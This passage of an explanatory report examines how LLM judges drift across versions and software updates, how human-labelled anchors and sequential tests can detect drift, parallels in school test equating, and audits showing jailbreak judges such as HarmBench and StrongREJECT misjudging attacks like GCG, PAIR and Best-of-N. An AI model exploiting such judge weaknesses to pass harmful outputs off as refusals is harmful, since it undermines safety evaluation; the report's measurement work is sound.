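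These tests rule out less than they may seem to. The fact packets covered only about 5% of the reviewer-verified flaws, and the certificates about 29%. The published examples of facts mostly restate the proposal, which the judge could already read, so they don't supply the outside knowledge that a newer model might have. The new Qwen could identify 29% of the proposals it was asked about, against 12% for the old one, and the shift was 0.155 SD larger on those it recognised, which hints at such knowledge. But the recognised proposals were also older and better rated, and the researchers call this their weakest finding.

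The old and new versions may also base their scores on different things in a proposal. Another language model compared the written reasons that the two versions gave for each proposal. Among Mistral and Gemma scores that had moved by at least a point, fewer than one in five came with essentially the same assessment as before. For Qwen, the share was 46%. Nobody checked these comparisons against human readers, but if they are roughly right, the upgrades often changed the judge's assessments as well as how it turned them into scores.

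### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a test to run before a new judge scores anything important. Both versions score a few dozen anchors from the same field, several times each, which takes about 200 calls. The anchors must include known good and known bad items. The researchers then ask three questions in this order:

1. Has the score collapsed? If more than half the scores fall on one value, or the separation between good and bad anchors is below 0.30, withhold the new judge.
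2. Has the order changed? If the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a second run, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions disagree about more than 10% of items at the pass mark? If so, and the order is intact, calibrate.

The researchers chose conventional thresholds and formalised them only after they had data from the experiment's second stage, so the rule's success on the three open pairs is weak evidence for it. They then froze the thresholds and tested them on two new pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its "flash" model. Neither had collapsed, and the rule recommended calibration for both.

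For the GPT pair, the researchers then scored the pool of 220 proposals. Scores shifted by 0.73 SD, and the versions disagreed at the pass mark on 33% of proposals, compared with 12.5% of anchors. Calibration cut the disagreement to 19%. The audit had led to a useful remedy but badly understated the problem, whereas for Gemma the anchors had overstated the shift. Anchors chosen to be clearly good or clearly bad can show whether a judge still works, but they may not show how far its scores have moved on ordinary items.

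The second question also has a problem, because the audit, taken literally, should have called for rescoring in every pair with repeated scores. In each of those pairs, including the Qwen and GPT pairs, the published figures show that the two versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. The researchers froze thresholds for the GPT and DeepSeek tests, but these covered only collapse and disagreement at the pass mark, so the test for a change of order has never been tried independently. Someone who cares about rankings should probably rescore after any upgrade if saved responses make it affordable.

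Three pairs of open judges and two of commercial ones are enough to show that newer judges are not always harsher, but too few to estimate how often an upgrade ruins a judge. An audit at replacement also can't catch changes between replacements. Detecting those requires continuous monitoring with anchors. The audit is possible only if the judge's version has a name.

### Larger judges, newer releases and repeated votes

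In a July 2026 study of judge replacement, Yang and colleagues asked whether a better model gives more accurate verdicts. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 series. The models judged items from four datasets of human judgements, three of which involved choosing the better of two answers.

Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models on those three collections showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both gains occurred between the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a collection of deliberately tricky pairs, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% between those two models. No MiniMax release differed from the one before by more than 2.2 percentage points. On PandaLM, a broader collection, the largest Qwen3 did slightly worse than the smallest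 (77% against 78%). No judge came first on all four collections.

Two judges with similar accuracy may get different items wrong, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable. The study found no clear difference between the MiniMax releases in these tests, but this doesn't prove that they are equally good.

The better judges were less biased. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers on LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 changed its verdict in 32% of cases and the MiniMax judges in 12% to 15%. Padding an answer with irrelevant text swayed the smallest Qwen3 about 55% of the time and the MiniMax judges about 13%.

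A popular way to make a judge more reliable is to ask it several times and take the majority vote. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five votes will be right 94% of the time. But a model that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again. Yang and colleagues measured how correlated the errors in repeated votes were, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means the votes are all right or all wrong together. On LLMBar, the Qwen3 judges scored 0.94 to 0.97 and the MiniMax judges 0.66 to 0.71.

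The extra votes therefore improved accuracy very little. The smallest Qwen3 went from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those that allowed for correlated errors were always within 2. Juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict. Voting can reduce random noise, but it won't correct a new release that is systematically too lenient.

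### When the judge changes under the same name

Zhang and Yang knew when they were changing the judge, but in November 2026 a judge changed during a study without anyone deciding to replace it. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) was testing whether compressing a language model changes how it responds to stereotypes. Two judges, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, labelled each answer, for instance as endorsing or rejecting the stereotype.

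A day after the first scoring, Ferrara had both judges label 150 of the answers again. Gemini had labelled 75 of them as endorsing a stereotype, and it now removed that label from 24 and added it to no others. Claude removed none of its endorsement labels and added seven.

The likely cause was the command-line program Ferrara used to reach Gemini. It updated itself between the two rounds, and its records afterwards showed about 520 extra tokens (word fragments) per request, which the program had inserted before Ferrara's prompt. If this explanation is right, the program changed while the model and the rubric stayed the same. Ferrara fixed the program at one version on 24 November but hadn't recorded which versions ran earlier.

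The effect was large enough to produce a false finding. In the original results, Gemini's labels showed endorsement only 0.4 percentage points lower in one moderately compressed model than in its uncompressed version. Ferrara later regenerated the compressed model's answers, and Gemini labelled them after the version was fixed. Endorsement now appeared 7 points lower than in the old labels for the uncompressed model. Claude found a difference of about one point or less both times, so a reader with only the Gemini figures could have wrongly concluded that compression makes a model less prejudiced. Ferrara made Claude the main judge and rescored samples in a single day for the comparisons that spanned the update.

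Some disagreement between days is normal, however. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a hosted judge 100 requests to rank ten candidates, then sent the same requests a day later. Only 78 rankings came back identical. A follow-up test found about as much disagreement within a single day as between two days, which suggests that overnight drift was not the cause. The rankings matched 80.5% of the time on the same day and 80.0% on different days.

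The researchers think the cause is probably that shared servers process many users' requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. Judges from four providers had similar problems, with typical match rates of 74% to 88%, and none of the information the providers returned could be used to predict how stable a judge would be.

An identical ranking of ten items is a demanding test. On the original 100 requests, the judge picked the same winner 95 times and put 98.6% of all pairs in the same order. The candidates were also often almost equally good, which made swaps more likely. Still, anyone who suspects judge drift needs to know how much the judge's results vary when the same test is repeated within an hour or an afternoon. Ferrara didn't report such a repeat test for Gemini, so some of the 24 lost labels may be noise. But noise alone would be unlikely to move so many labels in one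 direction and none in the other, and the extra tokens are independent evidence of a change.

### Trained judges and the models that come after them

Some developers train a smaller model specifically to judge instead of prompting a general one. They can freeze it and avoid surprises like Ferrara's, but the models whose answers it grades will keep changing. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025; published at the ICLR conference in 2026) tests how well such a judge handles these changes.

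Three open models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, were trained to pick the correct answer from a pair containing one right and one wrong answer. One set of judges was trained on answers from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2, and another on answers from newer, stronger ones such as Gemma 3. A judge got credit only if it chose correctly with the answers shown in both orders, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

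On competition mathematics, every judge trained on older answers did worse with newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points depending on the model and training method. Before any training as judges, the three underlying models also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the newer answers, so much of the drop probably comes from stronger models making mistakes that are harder to spot, rather than from the judges ageing.

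Comparing retrained judges with older ones gives cleaner evidence, because both grade the same answers. Judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones by 0.3 to 7.6 points when grading newer answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, the advantage ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points. An outdated training set therefore reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends on the subject.

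Grading older models' answers with newer judges was easier than the reverse. On older models' mathematics answers, the newer judges scored between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than the judges trained on those answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that a retrained judge can replace its predecessor with little loss. That is fair for accuracy, but the study didn't test whether the old and new judges make the same mistakes, which is necessary for a benchmark to keep its old scores.

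New questions reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. The 24-billion-parameter judge with the best results on newer answers scored 81% when it graded fresh answers to mathematics questions from its training set, and 71% on questions it hadn't seen. Replacing a benchmark's questions to stay ahead of the models may therefore make a trained judge less accurate. All of these tests used questions with a known correct answer, so they don't show how quickly a judge of harmful content would go out of date.

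## Human-labelled anchors that show whether the judge or the system changed

Ferrara found the change in Gemini by having it relabel old answers. A company that monitors a chatbot all year needs to run a check like that continuously, because if the company misreads a fall in scores, it may undo a good update or dismiss a real fault. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the chatbot got worse or the judge got stricter, by mixing human-labelled anchors into the stream of new answers.

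### How the method separates the two

A cheap judge model scores every new answer, and a strong one, whose calls cost eight times as much, scores a random sample (30% in Li's main set-up). The monitor uses the strong judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's errors, a technique called prediction-powered estimation. It separately tracks each combination of rubric and topic (for example, helpfulness in creative writing) and raises an alarm if quality in any of them falls clearly below its earlier level. When Li averaged over all topics instead, the monitor failed in every run to detect a mild fall in one topic.

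This product monitor relies on the strong judge's scores, so a stricter judge can set off the same alarm as a worse chatbot. The company uses anchors, which are answers with human labels, to find out which of the two changed. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside perhaps 200 anchors, has the strong judge score them all, and records the average difference between the judge's scores and the human labels. Then, after every fifth new answer, the strong judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor.

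A change in the chatbot can't affect the anchors because they are stored text. If the company releases a worse chatbot in May, the answers it saved in March still read the same, and an unchanged judge will on average give them the same scores. A change in the judge can affect both the anchors and the new answers. This leads to one of three verdicts:

- **None:** neither the product monitor nor the anchors have raised an alarm.
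- **Judge:** the anchors have raised an alarm, either before the product monitor or within a set number of answers after it. This waiting period is the guard window.
- **System:** the product monitor has raised an alarm, and the guard window has passed without one from the anchors.

The guard window is necessary because the product monitor may raise an alarm over a stricter judge before the anchors do. Suppose the product monitor raises its alarm at answer 700 and the anchors raise theirs at answer 850. With a guard window of 50 answers, the company would wrongly blame the chatbot at answer 750. With a window of 300, it would still be waiting at answer 850 and would correctly blame the judge. However, confirming a real fault in the chatbot would then take up to 300 answers longer.

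If the judge and the chatbot have both changed, the verdict is "judge", because an alarm based on a changed judge can't be trusted. The company then has to check the chatbot another way, such as by running the old judge on recent answers or asking people to label them.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

A statistical test run once at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. Rerunning it after every new score adds more chances of a false alarm. Li's method avoids this by measuring evidence as the wealth of an imaginary bettor who starts with 1 unit and bets that the judge has changed.

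The method first turns each anchor's score into a gap, with the judge's score and the human label both on a scale from 0 to 1:

gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.50 means that the judge and the humans agree. The baseline is the average gap at the start. A bettor who suspects that the judge has become more lenient multiplies the current wealth, after each anchor, by

1 + bet × (gap − baseline)

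Another bettor, who suspects the judge has become stricter, uses (baseline − gap) instead. Both must choose their bet sizes before seeing the next gap.

If the judge hasn't changed, the gaps average out at the baseline and the game is fair, so the bettor can't expect to profit. A bettor who starts with 1 unit and can't go into debt then has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts, so the company can check the wealth after every anchor and stop as soon as it passes the threshold.

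Suppose the baseline is 0.50, and after a change in the judge every observed gap is 0.53. The judge is scoring 0.06 higher than before, which is about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. With a bet of 0.5, the wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 1.015 per anchor. It reaches 4.4 after 100 anchors and about 20 after 200 anchors, and it passes 200 after about 356 anchors.

Real gaps vary between anchors, which slows this growth. If they alternated between 0.28 and 0.78, the average would still be 0.53, but the wealth would fall by 11% and then rise by 14%. That is a gain of only 1.5% for every two anchors, so passing 200 would take more than 700 anchors.

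Larger bets can bring the wealth past 200 sooner. With a baseline of 0.50, the largest permitted bet is 2, which would pass 200 after 91 anchors if every gap were 0.53. But a single anchor with a gap of 0.10 would then reduce the wealth by 80%. Li's method sets each bet from the earlier gaps, and bets more when they have differed consistently from the baseline.

Each rubric has two bettors, so adding rubrics requires a higher threshold to limit the overall chance of a false alarm. If that limit is 10%, the threshold is 2 × 5 / 0.10 = 100 for five rubrics and 200 for ten.

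### What the tests found

Li simulated the monitoring with stored scores for two public datasets. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot answers that people rated on five qualities, and TL;DR contains summaries that people rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 answers, and any change came after the 300th. Li ran each case 60 times with different random draws.

The strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed in two realistic ways. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it and scored slightly more leniently on nearly every quality. In the other, the model stayed the same but was given a new prompt to penalise every flaw and choose the lower score when in doubt. In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the chatbot also got worse, and "judge" still counted as the correct verdict.

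| Change in the judge | Anchors and guard window | Correct on HelpSteer2 | Correct on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 50 anchors, one after every 20 answers | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| New model | 200 anchors, one after every 5 answers | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 200 anchors, window of 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 200 anchors, window of 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
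| Stricter prompt | 200 anchors, window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Li's text gives the last TL;DR result as 240 correct verdicts out of 240, but the published results list only 120 runs, all with correct verdicts. The stricter prompt lowered scores more on summaries than on chatbot answers, so the anchors showed the change sooner.

The 60 out of 60 result for the new model is limited evidence for the method. All 60 runs used the same replacement, so they show how much detection depends on the random draw, not how often the method would catch other changes. Two of the alarms also seem to have come before the change, since Li's comparison with other methods puts the detection rate at 97%. The change was also unlikely to be misattributed to the chatbot, because the product monitor reacts only to falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. The stricter prompt better tests whether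 the method identifies the correct cause.

Too few anchors can delay detection and also lead the method to blame the chatbot for a change in the judge. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used 50 anchors, with one scored after every 20 answers and a guard window of 50. The product monitor usually reacted long before the anchor monitor, and the method wrongly blamed the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. Li's proof shows that if only the chatbot changes, the chance of a "judge" verdict is at most 10%. It sets no such limit on wrongly blaming the chatbot when the judge changes, although Li writes that the method guarantees against this mistake. The company therefore has to provide enough anchors for the size of change it wants to catch.

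When nothing had changed, the method raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset. A z-test, which checks whether an average has moved, was repeated after every anchor and raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the unchanged TL;DR streams. Page–Hinkley, another traditional method, raised few false alarms after calibration on streams known to be unchanged, but it detected the new model in only 8% of the HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of the TL;DR runs.

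The main set-up costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer. The cheap judge accounts for 12.5 percentage points, the strong judge's sample for about 30 and the anchors for 20. A version that costs 21% as much missed most real faults in the chatbot. Even the main set-up caught only 41 of 60 on HelpSteer2, against 56 of 60 on TL;DR. These costs don't include human labels, which Li took from the existing datasets. At Li's prices, the strong judge could score all 1,200 answers for less than two dollars, so a company without existing labels would probably spend far more on labelling its 200 anchors.

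### What steady anchors can't rule out

If the anchors' scores move by more than chance would explain, something about the judging has changed, but stable scores don't rule out a change in the judge.

A change may be too small to detect with the number of anchors used. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, compared successive versions of several judges on the same essays. With 20 anchor essays, a test could detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth change lowered scores by only 19 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation in human scores, and detecting it needed about 100 essays. The paper recommends basing the number of anchors on the smallest shift that would matter.

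The essay study needed fewer anchors than Li partly because some of its shifts were much larger. It also compared each essay's new score with its old one, which removes the differences between essays. Li's method compares each gap with the average for the whole set, so differences between anchors add noise. Using each anchor's own earlier score might make Li's method faster.

A judge may also change only on a kind of answer that the anchors rarely or never include. Suppose it starts scoring computer code 0.20 higher and everything else as before. If 5% of the anchors contain code, their average score rises by only 0.01, and the average gap by 0.005. At a steady bet of 0.5, the wealth would take more than 2,100 anchors to reach 200. If none of the anchors contain code, the alarm will sound only by chance. Li's method has this weakness because it pools anchors from all topics, although its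 product monitor follows each topic separately.

Splitting the anchors by topic also slows detection. HelpSteer2 has six topics in Li's set-up, so 200 anchors would leave about 33 for each, and the threshold would rise from 100 to 600. For a topic with one sixth of the anchors, detecting a change would take roughly eight times as long as detecting an equally large change across all topics with the pooled method. A company that cares especially about one topic could give it its own anchor set.

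Averages can hide changes even on the anchors. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a different correctness score from Gemini 3.1 Pro on 30% of the HelpSteer2 answers, but the average moved by less than 0.01 because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Some of those differences may be normal variation between runs. An average over the anchors can also mislead about ordinary answers, as it did for Gemma in Zhang and Yang's experiment. Counting how many anchor scores rose and how many fell would reveal some of what the average misses.

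A new judge that agrees better with people can also set off the alarm, because Li's baseline is the old judge's average gap, which may not be 0.50. The human labels are the same in the average gap and the baseline, so they cancel out when the method compares the two, and rescoring unlabelled answers would also reveal that the judge had changed. The labels are needed to find out whether it had moved closer to human judgement or further away.

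Li's guarantee against false alarms also assumes an exact baseline. That assumption holds in the simulation, which looks up stored scores, but a live judge may score the same answer differently each time. A company should therefore score every anchor several times at the start and use the average as the baseline.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

Exam boards faced a similar problem long before language models. They write new questions every year because pupils may have seen the old ones, and the new test may be easier or harder than the last. Test equating adjusts scores so that different versions can be compared. The usual method includes some old questions in each new test. If this year's pupils do no better on those anchor questions than last year's pupils did, a rise on the rest of the test probably means that the new questions are easier.

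The best-known failure occurred in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US pupils. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) report in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* that between 1984 and 1986 reading scores fell substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. They ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but couldn't tell from the existing data whether changes in how the test was given had caused the drop.

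The government appointed a panel of 15 experts. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that most blamed the decline on changes in the test and its administration. Pupils had taken it 22 days earlier in the school year than in 1984 and had answered more questions about their background. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real and that a move away from phonics might have harmed weaker readers. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

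NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to investigate the 1986 drop in reading scores. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) concluded that most of the drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, according to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The report still found a slight decline in 1986 and a recovery by 1988, which it could not fully explain. It advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) later attributed the anomaly partly to the order and context of the questions.

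Florida had a similar problem 20 years later. The share of third-graders who counted as proficient in reading jumped from 67% in 2005 to 75% in 2006, then fell to 69%. Geisinger, Foley and colleagues (2007), in *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test Grade 3*, found that the anchor questions in the 2006 test appeared on average 19 places earlier than when they were last used. Pupils tend to do better on earlier questions, so the equating probably counted the effect of the move as an improvement in reading. The reviewers considered this by far the most likely explanation, though they could not exclude others. They advised against rescoring the test because no formula could correct for the moved questions.

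Keeping the text of the anchors fixed is therefore not enough. An LLM judge should score them with the same prompt, settings and software as the new answers. If the company uses different programs for the anchors and the new answers, an update like the one Ferrara traced could affect only the new answers. Each anchor should also be sent to the judge in a separate request. If the judge sees anchors and new answers together, a worse chatbot may make the anchors look better by comparison, so a change in the anchors' scores would no longer show that the judge had changed.

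### Choosing and renewing the anchors

Geisinger and colleagues explain that anchor questions should represent the whole test in content and difficulty. For an LLM judge, this means drawing them from ordinary recent answers, including mediocre and borderline ones, across all the topics the system handles. Rare but important kinds of answer should be overrepresented and their results reported separately.

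Anchors can leak into a judge's training. If a vendor trains its next model on the anchors and their labels, the new judge may agree with people on those answers without having improved on others. This risk is greatest with public datasets such as HelpSteer2 and TL;DR. Keeping the labels private reduces it, but the vendor of a hosted judge still receives the text of an anchor each time the judge scores it. A company can check for a leak by keeping a second set of anchors that it rarely uses. If agreement with people improves on the regular anchors but not on the second set, a leak is one likely reason. A leak into the chatbot's training doesn't matter here, because the anchors are answers it has already given.

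NAEP published some of its questions after each assessment and never used those again, so its supply of secret old questions kept shrinking (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). Since 2004 Florida has used anchor questions that don't count towards pupils' marks, so the state can publish the rest of the test and keep the anchors secret. A benchmark can likewise publish its prompts but not its anchors.

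Human labels also become outdated. Li warns that an alarm is weaker evidence of judge drift if the human standard has changed. Old labels can't set off an alarm by themselves, because an unchanged judge still gives the same answers the same scores, but they can make a better judge look worse. If a company broadens its definition of harmful advice and updates the judge's rubric to match, the judge will disagree more with the old labels even if it applies the new policy perfectly. The company can check for this by asking current annotators to relabel some old anchors without seeing the original labels. If the new labels differ, the human standard has probably changed, and the company should report that separately from any change in the judge.

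Replacing old anchors all at once would break the link to earlier scores. NAEP avoided this in 2004, when it wanted to replace outdated reading passages and modernise its long-term test. *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* describes how NAEP randomly assigned pupils to an old-style or a new-style test in the same year. NAEP then set the two averages equal for pupils who had not received special accommodations, such as those given to some pupils with disabilities. This adjustment partly explains why the overall averages matched closely. Results also matched for nearly every group of pupils, which is better evidence and suggests that NAEP could continue the old series with the new test.

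A judge makes this easier because it can score both sets of anchors without getting tired or remembering the answers. Suppose the old anchors have an average gap of 0.50 and the new ones 0.54 when the same judge scores them in the same week. The 0.04 difference comes from the anchors, so 0.54 becomes the baseline for the new set. If the new set later shows 0.57, the 0.03 increase comes from the judge. Using both sets together for a while would also show whether a change in the judge affects them alike. Zwick and colleagues similarly recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

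Each replacement adds some uncertainty. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured this when the judge changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which lowered the scores of identical essays by 133 points. Correcting each version with 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline on average, but any single correction still had a typical error of 6.6 points. After four such corrections with independent errors, the typical error would be about 13 points. A monitor like Li's also has a new 10% allowance for false alarms each time it restarts with a new baseline, so frequent restarts lead to more false alarms.

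Sometimes the old anchors are so out of date that no replacement can measure the same thing. According to Haertel, NAEP dropped science from its long-term series after 1999 because the content of the questions was seriously out of date and it was unclear how to write comparable new ones.

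## Checking jailbreak judges against new human labels

Anchors can show that a judge has changed, but a judge that still scores these old answers correctly may misjudge answers from newer models and attacks. To check for this, people have to label recent answers without seeing the judge's verdict. Researchers have often done this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse. The makers of the main jailbreak judges reported close agreement with people, but a 2026 audit found judges doing little better than chance. Much of this difference comes from which answers people labelled.

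### What the first validations tested

*HarmBench* (2024) is a collection of harmful requests with a judge that its makers trained from Meta's Llama 2. To check the judge, people labelled about 600 answers from many models under many kinds of attack, including both answers the judge had marked as successes and answers it had marked as failures. The judge agreed with people on 93.2% of them, compared with 88.4% for an earlier judge based on GPT-4. The test wasn't fully independent, because the researchers had tuned instructions for GPT-4 until its labels matched people's on those same answers, then trained their judge on GPT-4's labels.

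Souly, Lu and colleagues argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced answers useless to an attacker. Their StrongREJECT judge gives refusals 0 and scores other answers up to 1 for being specific and convincing. They tested it on 1,361 answers from four models, covering 60 requests and 17 kinds of attack, and used the median rating from five paid labellers as the correct score. The average error was 0.077 for a version that prompts a general model and 0.084 for a smaller, fine-tuned version. On answers that the labellers had rated above zero, the errors rose to 0.196 and 0.244. The published averages imply that about three quarters of the answers were completely harmless, so the low overall error mostly reflects easy cases.

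For *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The researchers then added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Their chosen judge, Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, matched the human labels on 90.7% of the 300 items. HarmBench's judge matched them on 78.3%, largely because it flagged many of the harmless examples.

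These projects also define success differently. HarmBench counts a malicious script as a success even if it contains bugs, because the model clearly tried to comply. StrongREJECT's labellers took points off for errors that made an answer less useful. Two judges could therefore each match their own project's annotators perfectly and still produce different success rates for the same answers.

Later tests of the same judges gave mixed but mostly respectable results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges on two human-labelled datasets and found that StrongREJECT and HarmBench consistently agreed strongly with the human labels, though a newer judge, JADES, did best. In a small study, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that HarmBench's judge had 82% accuracy and a kappa of 0.64.

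### The 6,642-label audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is the largest of these checks. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. They used five methods: direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored every answer, and people rated only those that scored above 0.5. The ratings, from 1 to 5, measured how far the model had tried to comply, whether or not its information was correct. A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

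The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves, and a commercial service labelled 4,272. The total of 6,642 matches the abstract, but the introduction gives 6,442. The paper also appears to swap two percentages. It reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, which is 22% harmful and 78% harmless, but it gives these percentages the other way round. It also notes that the counts fall as the ratings rise, which fits this reading.

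People confirmed only 22% of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, once the reversed shares are corrected. The sample depends on the attacks used and on how many answers each one generated, so this figure doesn't estimate how often StrongREJECT is right in general. But it is far from the agreement reported in 2024.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's judge, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They used a subset of 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in its text and 53% in a caption.

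The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. On answers to direct prompting, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average. Accuracy also varied between topics, and between individual requests on the same list. Moving the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" didn't solve the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the chance that JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful answer above a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

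Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks matter partly because some confuse the tested model and make it produce hallucinated answers, which common judges tend to mistake for successes. Such an attack can look stronger than another simply because it causes more false positives.

False positives matter more when an attack gets many tries. In the audit, Best-of-N drew up to 10,000 answers per request. If one flagged answer counts as a success, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will almost certainly report a success over 10,000 answers, even if the model never complied. The researchers corrected for false positives by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm. In the example they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

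That change of order is a serious warning, but the correction is rough. Multiplying the reported rate by precision leaves TPR × α, which is too low unless the judge catches every success. The corrected rate can also be too low when the judge has flagged several answers to the same request. If precision is 20% and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five flagged answers is a real success is 67%. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

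Human labels were still needed even with several judges. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. When three judges all misjudged an answer, the fourth was much less accurate than usual. The researchers propose a benchmark of the 41 requests that judges handle best, which raises average accuracy to 70%. But they chose those requests based on how well the judges had done on them, so some of the gain may not carry over to new answers. Dropping the requests that are hardest to judge also changes what the benchmark measures.

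### How 93% and a coin flip can both be true

HarmBench's judge now has very different scores from different samples.

| Test | Answers in the sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* | About 600, both flagged and passed by the judge | 93% |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | A small sample | 82% |
| Chao and colleagues | 200 answers to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples | 78% |
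| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Answers to direct prompting that StrongREJECT had flagged, half of them really harmful | 45% or 58%, depending on the model |

The audit's near-chance accuracy applies only to hard cases, because the audit left out every answer that StrongREJECT had passed. Those included nearly all plain refusals, which judges usually classify correctly. If a benchmark has 9,000 plain refusals and 1,000 harder answers, a judge that gets all the refusals right but only 55% of the harder answers is still right 95.5% of the time.

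The sample was also hard because one judge had already mislabeled all its harmless answers as harmful. Any judge with similar weaknesses was bound to do badly on them.

Hard cases still matter because they can determine the score. In the example, the judge makes 450 mistakes. If all of them are false positives, they add 4.5 percentage points to the attack success rate, so a model with a true rate of 3% would be measured at 7.5%.

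The choice of sample doesn't explain the whole difference either. HarmBench's judge made 41 mistakes on the 600 answers in its original validation set. If it flagged about half of them, as the description suggests, people must have confirmed at least 86% of the flagged answers. In the audit, people confirmed 22% of the answers StrongREJECT flagged. The judges, tested models, attacks and human labellers all differed, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

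The audit's biggest gap is that it cannot measure how many successful jailbreaks StrongREJECT missed. The researchers left out the answers that StrongREJECT had not flagged as successful, because labelling them would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. The data can still show where the four other judges missed a success that StrongREJECT caught.

Such misses can outweigh false positives. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their judge on 600 human-labelled answers, chosen to measure both kinds of error. The judge agreed with people 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones. With those error rates, a reported success rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 37%. Checking only flagged answers would have hidden the misses and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

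### A judge that never reported a success

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) found a more extreme case of missed successes. It combined 100 harmful requests with nine families of attack and gave the resulting 900 prompts to two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Eight language models then used the same rubric to label each saved response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The reference label was the majority verdict of three calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Bin Safi does not treat as ground truth.

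Llama-3.1-8B's labels matched the reference labels for 78.0% of Gemma's answers. The judge labeled none of the answers as compliant, although 128 were compliant according to the reference labels, so a benchmark that used it would have reported an attack success rate of zero for Gemma.

In the reference labels, 644 of the 900 answers were refusals, so a judge that called everything a refusal would have agreed 71.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B's kappa of 0.45 was low enough to raise doubts, but it didn't show that one of the four labels was missing.

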